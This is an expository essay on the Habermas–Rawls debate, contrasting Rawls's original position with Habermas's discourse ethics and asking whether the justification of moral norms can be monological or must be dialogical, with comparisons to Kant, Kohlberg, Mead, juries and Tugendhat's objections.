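# Monological and Dialogical Justification in the Habermas–Rawls Exchange

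## The original position, discourse ethics and the exchange of 1995

The Habermas–Rawls exchange is a debate in moral and political philosophy about how people can justify principles that bind all of them. John Rawls (1921–2002), an American philosopher, held that the principles of a just society are those that people would choose in an imagined situation where nobody knows their own place in that society. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, objected that one person can carry out this reasoning alone, whereas justifying a norm for many people requires actual argument among those it affects. He called reasoning that one person could complete alone monological, and justification through an exchange of reasons dialogical. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Habermas's article on Rawls and Rawls's reply in March 1995, but the disagreement had begun more than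 a decade earlier.

Rawls and Habermas both start from Immanuel Kant, who proposed in the eighteenth century that a person test a rule of action by asking whether he could will it as a law for everyone. Kant called this test the categorical imperative. Someone who means to borrow money on a false promise fails it, because if everyone promised falsely, no lender would believe a promise and the plan would fail. Rawls and Habermas keep the idea that a norm must be one that all could will, but both try to do without Kant's metaphysics. Gledhill (2011), in *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure*, recalls that Rawls described his imagined choice as a procedural interpretation of the categorical imperative. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, complains that Kant addressed the imperative to a single "you", as though each person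 could perform the test in private. Habermas replaces it with a principle about discussion.

### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes society as a cooperative venture in which everyone gains but people quarrel because each wants a larger share of the gains. Principles of social justice settle the quarrel. They apply to what he calls the basic structure, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as legal protection for freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property and the family. People do not choose which of these institutions they grow up under, and much of what they can expect from life depends on their starting place in them. Rawls therefore asks on what terms free and equal people would agree to live together. He takes this question from the social-contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, but the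 people in his contract agree on principles by which they will later judge constitutions and laws, rather than agreeing to join a particular society or set up a government.

The original position is an imagined meeting at which representatives of free and equal citizens, whom Rawls calls the parties, choose principles of justice. Each party is rational in the economist's sense of choosing effective means to given ends, and takes no interest in how the others fare. Rawls denies that this makes them egoists, because a party may represent someone whose most important aims are religious or charitable. The party does not also try to advance anyone else's aims.

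Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the parties do not know whom they represent, or that person's class, social position, talents, intelligence, strength, psychological leanings or conception of the good (their view of what makes a life worth living). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they also do not know their society's historical circumstances. They keep general knowledge of psychology, economics, politics and biology, and they know that all citizens have an interest in forming and pursuing a conception of the good and in acting from a sense of justice.

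A comparison with Locke, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Rawls's lectures, shows the purpose of the veil. Locke's contractors know everything about themselves. Women, and men without property, could rationally give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of settled government, leaving a small class of propertied men to rule. They would consent only because of the bargaining positions they started with. Behind the veil, nobody has an advantage to press or a weakness to make up for. Rawls argues that because this situation is fair to everyone, whatever the parties agree to in it is also fair, which is why he calls his theory "justice as fairness".

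The veil also creates a difficulty, because a representative who does not know what a client wants cannot tell which arrangement would serve the client best. Rawls's solution is a list of primary goods, which he takes citizens to need whatever their aims. These are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. A monk and a stockbroker want very different lives, but each needs the freedom to lead his own and some material means to do it. The parties compare principles by the primary goods that the person they represent could expect under each. Since that person could be anyone, a self-interested party has to consider everyone's interests and so chooses impartially.

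The parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice from the history of philosophy. The main rival to Rawls's proposal is the principle of utility, under which the best institutions are those that produce the greatest sum of satisfaction. Rawls argues that the parties would prefer two principles. The first gives every citizen equal basic liberties, among them freedom of conscience, thought and association, equal political rights and the protection of the rule of law. The second governs inequalities. Offices and positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and differences of income, wealth and authority are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last condition is the difference principle. The liberties take priority, so a government may not trade them away for economic growth.

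Suppose two groups of equal size could live under any of three economic systems. An equal system gives each group 10 units of income, a moderately unequal one gives them 30 and 15, and a very unequal one gives them 60 and 8. If satisfaction is proportional to income, the principle of utility favours the very unequal system, whose total is 68, compared with 45 and 20 for the others. The difference principle favours the moderately unequal system, because the poorer group gets more there than under either alternative. Rawls's objection to the principle of utility is that nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss merely to increase the total, and a party behind the veil may represent someone who would have to live on 8 units.

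This meeting is hypothetical, and Rawls does not claim otherwise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind people as an actual one does. Rawls's defenders answer that the original position helps people work out what follows from convictions about fairness they already hold, such as that being rich is no ground for special treatment under a constitution, and that it creates no new obligations. This is why Rawls calls it a "device of representation". The argument then depends on whether those convictions are sound and whether the parties would reason from them as he supposes. Rawls treats these as separate questions and allows that a reader may accept his description of the choice but reject his two principles, or the reverse.

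### Discourse ethics

Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel built their account of morality, discourse ethics, on a theory of communication. According to this theory, anyone who speaks in earnest raises validity claims, which the speaker must back with reasons if a hearer challenges them. A nurse who tells a colleague that he should not have discussed a patient with the patient's brother claims that he did so, that a norm of confidentiality rightly forbids it, and, by implication, that she means what she says. The colleague can dispute any of these claims. Moral theory concerns the claim to rightness, which Habermas treats as analogous to a claim to truth because people can argue for it and can be mistaken. The analogy is limited because norms, Habermas points out, belong to a social world that does not exist apart from the beliefs and practices of its members. Agreement on a norm therefore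 helps to make the norm worthy of recognition, whereas agreement on a factual statement only indicates that the statement is true.

Most of the time nobody raises such challenges. When a shared understanding breaks down, the people involved can stop and argue over the disputed claim in order to convince one another, and Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this. Bargaining and giving orders fall outside it. A practical discourse is an argument of this sort about whether a norm is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* distinguishes three levels of rules for it. At the lowest level are logic and the consistent use of words. Next come duties of sincerity and accountability: participants assert only what they believe, and they justify it on request or explain why they will not. The highest level protects the discussion against coercion and inequality, and here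 Habermas borrows from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

- Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question a claim, put forward a claim, or voice attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use force or pressure, inside the discussion or outside it, to keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas offers these rules as a sample. He thinks people already rely on them whenever they argue in earnest, and he finds them by looking for a particular kind of self-contradiction. For example, someone who reports that a committee became convinced of a plan after excluding the plan's opponents undermines his own report, because a committee that shut out objections can hardly be called convinced. Apel believed that a minimal ethics follows directly from such presuppositions. Habermas makes the weaker claim that the test reveals the rules, and he denies that any particular moral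 norm follows from them.

Two principles state the purpose of the discussion. One is the discourse principle, (D), which in its 1983 wording holds that only those norms can claim validity that "meet (or could meet) with the approval of all" affected "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse". (D) sets a condition that a justified norm would meet, but it gives the participants no method for finding such a norm.

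Discourse ethics tests norms by the universalization principle, (U). In its 1983 wording, a norm is valid only if "all affected can accept the consequences and the side effects" which the norm's "general observance can be anticipated to have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests", and if they prefer those consequences "to those of known alternative possibilities". Habermas compares (U) with the principle of induction, since it takes participants from their separate interests to a norm for everyone, much as induction takes scientists from single observations to a general law. If the proposed norm were that all shops close on Sunday, shop workers, owners, churchgoers and people whose day of rest is Saturday would each have to explain how general observance of the rule would affect them and weigh how it would affect the others. A Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturday would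 lose two days' trade a week. If he cannot freely accept that loss after hearing the others' reasons, the rule fails.

Habermas later reworded both principles. In 1992 he widened (D) to cover all norms of action, including legal ones. The valid norms are those "to which all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse". (U) became the special rule for moral norms. By 1996 it required that everyone concerned could freely accept, together with the others, what would foreseeably happen to each person's interests and "value-orientations" if people generally followed the norm. The mention of value-orientations brings people's worldviews into the discussion alongside their interests.

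Habermas also changed the order of his argument. In 1983 he tried to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and an idea of what it means to justify a norm, and then inferred (D) from (U). Later he started from (D) and presented (U) as a hypothesis that (D) suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that hardly any of his followers or critics think a logical derivation of (U) succeeds. A critic of Rawls who relies on (U) therefore cannot claim that everyone who argues has already accepted it.

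Both theories test principles by agreement, but the agreement is of different kinds. Rawls's parties know nothing of their own circumstances and seek the best terms for the person they represent, whereas participants in a practical discourse know who they are and try to convince people who differ from them. Habermas therefore insists that the acceptance (D) requires must rest on reasons that everyone finds convincing, unlike a contract that each person signs for his own ends. Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), draws the contrast too sharply when he describes Rawls's parties as rational egoists, a label Rawls rejects. He is right, though, that they never have to imagine themselves in one another's position, a practice that Habermas, borrowing from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, calls ideal role-taking. McCarthy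 also concedes in a note that Rawls did not intend the parties to directly depict how people reason morally.

### The order of the texts

*A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Habermas's essay "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification" followed in a German collection in 1983 and already contains the charge that an individual could complete Rawls's procedure alone. McCarthy introduced the English translation of the collection. Habermas extended his theory to law and democracy in *Between Facts and Norms* (German 1992, English 1996). Rawls meanwhile revised his own theory in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which is about a society whose members disagree, reasonably and lastingly, over religion, morality and philosophy. Rawls calls their wider outlooks on these matters comprehensive doctrines, and he hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people support one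 political conception of justice, each from within their own doctrine.

The two articles of March 1995 concern this later book as much as the earlier one. Kędziora (2019), in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*, finds three criticisms in Habermas's "Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason". Habermas doubts that the original position fully captures impartial judgment. He thinks Rawls blurs the difference between a conception of justice that is justified and one that people merely accept, and he accuses Rawls of ranking liberal rights above democratic self-government. He nevertheless called their disagreement a dispute within the family. Rawls's "Political Liberalism: Reply to Habermas" is 49 pages long, compared with Habermas's 23, and is almost entirely a defence. Rawls's main remark about Habermas's own philosophy is that it is a comprehensive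 doctrine, whereas justice as fairness is confined to politics. Later editions of *Political Liberalism* include the reply as Lecture IX.

Habermas answered in 1996 with "'Reasonable' versus 'True', or the Morality of Worldviews", on whether a theory of justice can avoid claiming to be true. The exchange ended with Rawls's death in 2002, but Habermas returned to it in 2011 in "Reply to My Critics", written for a collection of essays on the dispute. Kędziora notes that Habermas explained there that he had meant his 1995 article as a review of *Political Liberalism* and had only gradually understood why Rawls stressed pluralism so much. This admission is a reason to check each of his criticisms against both of Rawls's books. Habermas died on 14 March 2026.

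### Two meanings of "justice"

Rawls and Habermas also use the word "justice" differently. Rawls's principles of justice apply to basic institutions and cover the distribution of income as well as rights. Gledhill explains that for Habermas, justice is to morality what truth is to science, so to call a norm just is to call it valid. Rawls would call a tax system unjust if it left the poorest worse off than they need be. Habermas would treat the tax system as a political question for citizens to settle in their own circumstances, and would reserve the word "justice" for matters such as equal standing before the law, where he thinks a universal justification is possible. He also criticized Rawls for designing the norms of a good society "on the drafting table", a job he thought belonged to the citizens.

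James Gordon Finlayson, a historian of the debate, concludes that discourse ethics and justice as fairness offer no point of comparison, since one is a theory of right conduct in general and the other a theory of political institutions. Kędziora disagrees, because Rawls's principles assign rights and duties and settle conflicting claims, which is the task Habermas gives to every norm of action. They also stand above the law, because legislators and framers of constitutions have to translate them into statutes, so they resemble moral norms in Habermas's sense more than legal ones. The two theories still differ in scope, since a promise between friends falls under (U) but not under Rawls's two principles. But Kędziora's argument is enough to leave the dispute open, because principles that assign rights and duties to every citizen are norms of action, and (D) applies to all such norms.

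## What monological and dialogical mean

Near the start of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks readers to imagine that the members of a society "choose together, in one joint act" the principles that will govern them. In §24, on the veil of ignorance, he writes that the same agreement can be viewed "from the standpoint of one person selected at random". So Rawls had said long before the 1995 exchange that one person can complete the procedure. Whether this admission damages his theory depends on what is wrong with such a procedure. Calling it "monological" does not settle that, because people use the word for several different features of a procedure.

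### One person selected at random

Rawls argues that the many parties behind the veil of ignorance can be treated as one. They all have the same information, since none of them knows anything that sets his own case apart. They also have the same motive. Each wants more primary goods rather than fewer, and none knows whether the person he represents is cautious or likes to gamble. Rawls adds that they are equally rational, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces the rest. He imagines a referee who carries proposals and reasons between the parties, forbids coalitions and announces when they have reached an understanding. He then concludes that the referee is unnecessary, because the parties would all deliberate in the same way without him.

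Bargaining disappears for the same reason. In a footnote, Rawls discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in which two musicians, Matthew and Luke, have to divide the evenings on which they can play. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play at once than neither. Luke, a pianist, has the opposite preference. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks something has gone wrong if Matthew gets nine more evenings because he minds the noise less. Behind the veil, neither man would know which instrument he played, so neither could threaten the other. One person who might turn out to be either of them could divide the evenings as well as the two could together.

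Rawls allows one exception. Because the parties know that they are contemporaries, they could agree to save nothing for later generations, so he changes his assumptions about their motives to prevent this. But the parties would be unanimous in this case too, and one person selected at random would reach the selfish answer as readily as all of them together. The problem is that none of them has a reason to care about later generations.

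The assumption of equal rationality is more doubtful than it looks, at least for the actual people who try to reason as the parties would. Like Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi started from a veil of ignorance. Fishkin (1992) recalls in *The Quest for Justice* that Harsanyi treated the choice as a gamble and arrived at average utilitarianism, the view that the best institutions produce the highest average satisfaction. Rawls writes that it must make no difference who takes up the viewpoint of a well-designed original position. His disagreement with Harsanyi shows that philosophers do not automatically meet this condition.

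The American political philosopher Michael Sandel concluded from §24 that the parties make no contract at all. In *Contract Theory and Justification*, a chapter of a book first published in 1982, Sandel (2012) asks why the fact that the parties would choose certain principles should give anyone a reason to think those principles just. In his reading, what matters is "not what they decide but what they discover". Two people who sign a lease need each other to make the agreement, whereas two people who work out that 17 is a prime number agree on something each could have found out alone. Sandel thinks the parties agree only in the second way, and he describes this as "the coming to self-awareness of an intersubjective being".

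Sandel is right that nobody in the original position strikes a bargain, but he goes too far when he merges the parties into one being. They have the same information but represent different people, some of whom will have the lowest incomes once the veil lifts. Rawls's case against the principle of utility depends on that. The idea of an agreement also matters even though one person can work out its terms. Rawls requires the parties to assess principles as ones that everyone will know to be in force, as people know the terms of a contract they have made. Someone reasoning alone must also respect this condition, and so cannot count a benefit in a rule's favour if it depends on most people not having heard of the rule.

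### Five questions

Some readers nevertheless see the original position as thoroughly social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts it with the impartial viewpoints of Hume, Smith and Kant because Rawls pictures a general agreement among members of a society, whereas they picture one person's judgment. Rubio Carracedo (1989), in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»*, defends a dialogical interpretation. He points out that Rawls replaces Kant's single, purely rational chooser with a group, and he compares this change to a move from the theory of individual decisions to the theory of cooperative games. McCarthy, however, in introducing Habermas, says that a person can carry out the same construction monologically.

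These writers agree about what Rawls wrote. They differ because the two words run together at least five questions:

- **How many people actually reason?** A family may solve a crossword together that any one of them could have solved alone, so the number of people at the table shows little about what the task requires.
- **Could one person in principle complete the procedure?** One person can solve a crossword but cannot get married alone. Monological justification, in the strict sense, is justification for which the answer is yes.
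- **Whose perspectives enter it?** A person can reason alone about everybody's interests, and a large committee can consider only its own.
- **Does actual agreement make the result valid, or only confirm it?** If a group had contracted in advance to settle its disputes in a certain way, Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, observes, that contract would be a powerful argument for settling them so. Two witnesses who agree that a car was red, by contrast, do not make it red.
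- **Who has authority to declare the result?** Everyone in the stands may see that a tennis ball landed out, but only the officials can call it.

Rubio Carracedo's argument is relevant to how many people Rawls describes, and perhaps to whose interests they consider, but it does not show that the procedure needs more than one reasoner. A cooperative game among players who cannot tell themselves apart and who all reason alike amounts to a single decision, as Rawls says in §24.

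### Six procedures compared

Kant's universal law test is the clearest example of a monological procedure. A man considering whether to borrow money on a false promise consults nobody, and the answer does not depend on anyone else's agreement. He imagines other people only as agents who follow his rule, and he need not ask what they want. Rawls suggests in a note that Kant must have assumed a kind of veil, under which the person does not know his own place in the world he imagines. Otherwise a rich man might will a world in which nobody helps anyone.

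The impartial spectator, a figure associated with Adam Smith, is an imagined observer who sympathizes with everyone involved but has no stake in the matter. As in Kant's test, a single person takes up this standpoint, but here everyone's feelings enter the judgment. Utilitarians can also have the spectator add up all the gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Rawls objects that this ignores the separateness of persons. His objection would stand even if the spectator knew perfectly what each person felt, so including every perspective does not guarantee that each will count in the right way.

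Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who studied how moral judgment develops, used the name "moral musical chairs" for a procedure that belongs to the sixth and highest of his stages of moral reasoning. As Fishkin reports it, the person deciding imagines being each person involved and considers what they would claim. Where two claims conflict, he imagines the two people changing places. Anyone whose claim depended on not recognizing the other's point of view should then drop it. He continues until the only claims left are those that people could still make after imagining themselves in everyone else's place.

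Kohlberg's example is a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying. A druggist has invented a cure but asks an exorbitant price for it, and Heinz, who cannot pay, steals the drug. The druggist claims that his right to his property comes before the wife's right to live. Kohlberg tests this claim by asking whether the druggist would still make it if he were the one dying. He answers that the druggist would "presumably" prefer his life to his property, and so rejects the druggist's claim and upholds the wife's. Kohlberg assumes this answer instead of hearing it from the druggist, which does little harm in a case this one-sided. Fishkin doubts that the method would work as well when an employer prefers a less qualified minority applicant to a more qualified white man. He finds it hard to imagine that the rejected man would accept the policy merely by putting himself in the other applicant's place.

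Kohlberg believed that his procedure and the original position were equivalent in substance. The legal scholar Michel Rosenfeld objected that the veil makes changing places trivial, because all the places look the same behind it. Fishkin, reviewing Rosenfeld's book, answered on Rawls's behalf that the veil hides the differences between places because they are morally irrelevant, and that once people know about them the exchange may never end in agreement. Rosenfeld still has a point about the claim of equivalence, because although one person can carry out either procedure, only Kohlberg's requires him to think his way into several different lives. Sonnert and Commons (1994), in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, go further than Rosenfeld and redefine the sixth stage as something that exists only between individuals, so that nobody could reach it alone.

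In ideal role-taking, as Mead described it, a person considers every interest involved and asks what would be good for everyone under the same conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mead expected this to produce a "larger self" that identifies with the interests of others. He also thought that people acquire a self by learning to see themselves as others see them, so the ability to take roles has a social origin. But someone who has the ability can still use it alone, which is why Habermas does not simply adopt Mead's idea. McCarthy explains that Habermas finds models of role-taking "insufficiently cognitive" and therefore builds the exchange of perspectives into a public discussion, in which each participant puts himself in the place of all the others while they argue about a norm.

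A jury trial is monological in some respects and dialogical in others. Usually twelve people reason together, although a single judge could weigh the same evidence, and in many trials one does. The jurors judge from their own points of view and learn about the lives of the defendant and the victim from testimony. If they agree that the defendant is guilty, their agreement makes the verdict legally binding, but it does not make it true that he committed the crime, and a unanimous jury can convict an innocent man. No juror can return the verdict alone, however well he has reasoned. The reasoning is therefore monological in the strict sense, but the authority to declare the result belongs to the group.

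Suppose two people with exactly the same beliefs, who weigh reasons in the same way, sit down to talk. Their conversation is real, but either of them could have predicted every word of it. When they agree, they learn nothing about whether they are right. They are like the man Wittgenstein imagined who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. The same would apply to Rawls's parties if they met to talk.

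| Procedure | Who actually reasons | Could one person complete it? | Perspectives that enter | What actual agreement does | Who declares the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's universal law test | One person | Yes | The agent's own | Nothing | The agent |
| Impartial spectator | One person | Yes | Everyone's, through imagined sympathy | At most confirms | Whoever takes up the standpoint |
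| Moral musical chairs | One person | Yes | Everyone's, as the decider imagines them | Confirms | The decider |
| Mead's ideal role-taking | One or more | Yes | Everyone's, as each person imagines them | Confirms | Each person for himself |
| Jury | Usually twelve | The reasoning, but not the verdict | The jurors' own, and others' through testimony | Makes the verdict binding, not true | The jury together |
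| Two people with identical beliefs | Two | Yes | One, held twice | Nothing | Either of them |
| Original position | Any number | Yes | One common viewpoint, on behalf of everyone | Confirms | Anyone who keeps to the restrictions |
| Practical discourse | Those affected who take part | No, in Habermas's view | Each participant's own | Helps to make the norm valid, in Habermas's view | The participants together |

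The entry for actual agreement in the original position needs explaining because agreement does more in Rawls's theory than confirm a result. Rawls relies on the fairness of the procedure to make its result just, an approach he calls pure procedural justice, but the agreement involved is the imagined agreement of the parties. Other fair procedures must be carried out to have this effect. Fair bets, for example, make the final distribution of the money fair only if people actually place them, whereas Rawls's principles can be justified without anyone meeting to agree on them.

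### What Habermas's objection requires

Habermas's objection cannot be about how many people actually reason. People prepare for any serious discussion by thinking alone, and a thousand people reasoning in separate rooms would be no closer to a discourse than one person would. In the 1983 essay, which Rubio Carracedo quotes, Habermas himself says that it is not enough for each individual to consider privately whether he can accept a norm and then vote.

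This remark helps with an ambiguity that the philosopher Christopher McMahon found in (U). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McMahon distinguishes weak dialogicality, in which people judge a norm independently and their judgments happen to concur, from strong dialogicality, in which everyone affected makes a single joint judgment. Habermas's remark about private votes commits him to something stronger than concurrence. McMahon thinks the strong version is incoherent because, if each participant has to suspend judgment until all the others have voted, nobody has a reason to judge from his own perspective. He also argues that as soon as one person deviates from a norm, it loses its validity, so nobody can criticize him for breaking it.

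Neither argument seems decisive. Participants can form provisional judgments, argue for them and revise them, while withholding only the claim that the norm is now justified. A thief who would be outraged at being robbed has broken a norm without withdrawing his assent to it. McMahon's second argument is stronger when someone breaks a norm because he sincerely rejects it. In that case, Habermas can no longer simply count who agrees and has to say whether the rejection rests on reasons that would survive discussion.

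In Rubio Carracedo's account, the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat accepted that everyone concerned should take part in justifying political norms. But he denied that moral reasoning needs communication, because one person can find the right moral reasons alone. The others' real agreement is still required because the norm will bind them, and agreeing is an act of will that expresses their autonomy. On this view, the reasoning is monological, but the authority to adopt its result is shared. Habermas rejected this view, replying that Tugendhat had confused the conditions for an agreement based on reasons with those for a fair compromise.

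His refusal shows that his objection needs more than the claim that one person can complete the reasoning in the original position, since Rawls says so himself. Habermas must also hold that no one person can complete the justification of a norm for everybody. In the same essay, he makes a separate complaint about authority, that Rawls presents his results as an expert's theory and not as one participant's contribution to a public argument. His example, the principle of average utility, is a poor one because Rawls argues against it. But the complaint could be fair even if Tugendhat were right about moral reasoning, just as an economist could work out the best tax rate alone and still have no right to levy it.

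Habermas can appeal to either perspectives or agreement to show that nobody can complete the justification alone. He may say that no one can know what a norm means for other people until they speak for themselves. Discussion is then needed because of human ignorance, and someone who knew everyone's mind perfectly could do without it. Or he may say that the actual agreement of those affected is part of what makes a norm valid. Then even perfect knowledge of their minds would not be enough, because knowing that a person would agree is not the same as having their agreement. This second argument addresses the strict sense of "monological", but it commits Habermas to a much stronger claim about what makes a norm right.

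## Habermas's argument that moral norms need real discussion

Habermas gave his reasons for requiring real discussion in the 1983 essay "Discourse Ethics". He starts from people who disagree over a norm. Suppose two brothers have always assumed that the unmarried one looks after their mother, and one day he refuses. The norm no longer settles who should care for her, and private voting, which Habermas rejects, would not help. In Rubio Carracedo's summary, such a conflict ends only when the people involved argue their way to a new agreement that they all recognize.

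So the brothers must talk if they want to live on good terms. It does not follow that talking is how they find out what they owe their mother. For this further claim Habermas has an argument about interests, which takes up only a few sentences of the essay. It has five steps:

1. A valid norm serves an interest that everyone affected has in common.
2. Each person is the last judge of what is in their own interest.
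3. People describe their interests in a shared language and in the light of shared values, so others can criticize those descriptions.
4. Someone reasoning alone can neither make other people's judgments for them nor supply their criticism of his own.
5. Therefore only real argument among those affected can justify a norm.

Steps 2 and 3 closely follow Habermas's wording. Step 1 restates what (U) requires of a norm, and step 4 extends his remark about shared values to the whole procedure. The conclusion changes Kant's test in a way that McCarthy had already described. A person submits his maxim to everyone else for testing instead of declaring that it holds for everyone. Habermas quotes McCarthy's formula, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it.

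### Interests in common

The first step is hard to interpret. A rule that drivers must make way for ambulances slightly delays every driver and helps only the people who fall ill. It serves a common interest in the sense that anyone might one day need an ambulance. But someone who defends the rule this way reasons much like one of Rawls's parties, who choose without knowing what they will need.

Habermas must mean something else, because the participants in a practical discourse know who they are. Under (U), the test is whether they could all freely accept the consequences of a rule, and people can accept a rule that benefits others more than themselves. A driver in perfect health might accept the delay after considering what it is like to be the patient. But then the common interest may not exist until after the discussion. A good sociologist could discover an interest that people already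 share without any discussion, but if they come to share it only by arguing, nobody can check the first step beforehand.

Habermas accepts that in some disputes people will find no common interest however long they talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) he looks first for norms that embody interests everyone can share and, failing that, for compromise. For example, two trade unions dividing a fixed pay rise may have nothing better to hope for than a fair bargain. His argument therefore covers only some disputes, and people may not know in advance whether it covers theirs.

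Even when people have a common interest, they may not find it. Rubio Carracedo repeats a joke by the Spanish philosopher Javier Muguerza that even an ideal community of speakers could be sure of agreement only if it were a communion of saints. Rubio Carracedo thinks that Rawls's restrictions make the parties' deliberation rigid but bring it to a result, whereas discussion as Habermas conceives it is freer but more likely to end without one. This is a practical difficulty for the fifth step. If only real argument can justify a norm and the argument produces no result, the brothers have no justified norm to follow, even though their mother still needs care.

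### The last word on one's own interests

The second step is more plausibly read as a claim about people's authority over their own interests than as a claim that they are never wrong about them. People clearly can be wrong. A diabetic who feels well may think she can do without insulin, and her doctor knows better. Habermas also cannot hold that people are never wrong about their interests, since he invites other people in his third step to criticize what they say. The doctor can tell the diabetic what will happen if she stops the injections, and he can argue with her, but he cannot decide for her whether a strict diet and daily injections are worth it to her.

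Habermas's later book *The Inclusion of the Other* supports this reading. Habermas writes there that moral commands lose their religious and metaphysical foundation once people no longer trust a "God's eye view". Without such a view, nobody can correct everyone else's account of their interests from above. In a critical review of Habermas, Blunden (2003) explains that people who can rely neither on God nor on their own imagination have to learn from one another, through discussion, how to put themselves in each other's place. Blunden also sees a drawback in this approach, because Kant's test told a person what to do, whereas Habermas offers guidance only about how to hold a discussion, which is little help to someone who has to decide tonight whether to keep a promise.

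If people have the last word on their own interests, anyone who wants to justify a norm has to ask them about those interests, but doesn't have to argue with them. For example, a health ministry could interview ten thousand diabetics about what they mind most in their treatment, and a single official could then use the answers to work out the fairest rule for distributing insulin pumps. The official would not have to guess at anyone's interests, but nobody would have taken part in a discourse. To rule this out, Habermas has to rely on the third step.

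### Needs described in shared words

Here Habermas relies on what he calls need interpretations. People understand their needs through words such as "privacy", "respect" or "a decent wage", rather than feeling a need first and naming it afterwards. Those words carry values that they share with others. For example, a father says he needs his daughter's respect, meaning that she should marry a man he approves of. Because he did not invent the word, she can answer that respect for a parent does not include obedience about marriage. If she persuades him, he understands the same interest differently, whereas in a bargain he would give up an interest in return for something else. The second and third steps are compatible because he still has the final say about what he needs, though he may use it to withdraw what he said before.

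This is the most original part of the argument. Rubio Carracedo sees in it Hegel's complaint that Kant's ethics sets aside history and the customs people live by. He thinks the complaint is fair against Rawls but exaggerated, because by 1980 Rawls was explicitly addressing his theory to modern democratic societies and starting from convictions in their tradition. Even so, the parties in the original position do not argue with one another about what "respect" means.

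Habermas concludes from the premise about shared values that individuals cannot revise those values monologically. This is true in the sense that no father can change by himself what people in his village mean by "respect". But he can discover by himself that he has misunderstood it. He might see a performance of *King Lear* and come home ashamed. Many moral reformers have also rejected the values they grew up with before they found anyone to agree with them.

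Tugendhat's objection to Habermas starts from a distinction between two kinds of rule, which Sánchez Limiñana (2022) explains in *La ética del discurso y las nuevas filosofías del sujeto*. Semantic rules fix what an expression means, and a speaker follows them whether he is talking to someone or thinking. Pragmatic rules are the additional ones he has to follow when he communicates. Tugendhat does not believe in a private language. He holds that people learn words from others but can then use them to think alone. Whether a norm is "equally good for everyone" is therefore a question about what this phrase means and whether it fits the norm, and a person thinking alone can ask it.

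Tugendhat seems right that a shared language does not by itself make reasoning a shared activity. Everyone learns arithmetic from a teacher but can then check a sum alone. Habermas can still say that people make particular kinds of mistake when they describe their own needs, and that they rarely notice these mistakes without help. The father needed *King Lear* because he had never listened to his daughter. This version of the third step is believable, but it is a claim about how people tend to go wrong, so it needs evidence.

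### Imagining and asking

The psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley looked for such evidence in a long series of experiments, published as *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They told some participants, but not others, to adopt another person's perspective. Participants then made judgments such as what emotion a face showed, whether a smile was genuine, whether someone was lying, or which activities their spouse would enjoy. Most people the researchers asked beforehand expected perspective-taking to help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. Participants who tried it relied less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more reliable. In a final experiment, participants predicted another person's views more accurately after talking with that person, but not after only imagining their perspective.

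These results count against the view that a conscientious person can work out other people's claims by imagining their lives. Kohlberg's moral musical chairs depends on this ability, since the person deciding has to supply the druggist's answer himself. The results affect Rawls less, because his parties rely on a list of primary goods instead of guessing what anyone enjoys or believes. But whoever draws up the list relies on a view of what people need.

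The experiments also provide only limited support for Habermas. The researchers scored each prediction against what the other person thought, felt or liked, so it is unsurprising that people did better after hearing from that person. Participants did not have to argue about a norm, and their spouses had nothing to gain by misleading them, whereas people negotiating over a dam or a pension have a reason to exaggerate. The findings therefore support the part of the fourth step that concerns other people's judgments of their interests, but they do not show whether arguing with those people improves anyone's moral judgment.

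Even the strongest findings of this sort would show only that people are poor at reading minds. Habermas claims more than this, and Tugendhat objects to what he adds.

### Discovery or a share in power

Tugendhat accepts the first step of the argument almost word for word. He too holds that a moral norm is justified when it is equally good for everyone. According to Sánchez Limiñana, Tugendhat describes the reasoning that establishes this in two stages. A person first recognizes that if the norm is justified, the others will agree to it. He then asks whether he and the others would accept the consequences of everyone obeying it. Other people's agreement is part of this reasoning from the beginning, but the person reasoning only has to think about it.

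Habermas makes agreement the test of a norm, provided that good reasons have convinced people. Tugendhat answers that the reasons are then the test, and the agreement is a result of them. This is a strong reply to the claim that agreement alone makes a norm right. It is weaker against the fourth step, because some of the relevant reasons are facts about how a norm would affect other people's lives, and a person reasoning alone may be unable to learn them.

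Tugendhat still wants everyone affected to actually agree, because those whom a law will bind are entitled to share in the power that makes it. A minister who is right that a bypass would benefit everyone in a town is still not entitled to build it if the residents vote against it, even for silly reasons. Tugendhat hopes that people will decide rationally, but he insists that nobody may disregard their decision for being irrational. The minister could have considered every argument about the bypass alone, but the decision also required the residents' actual votes.

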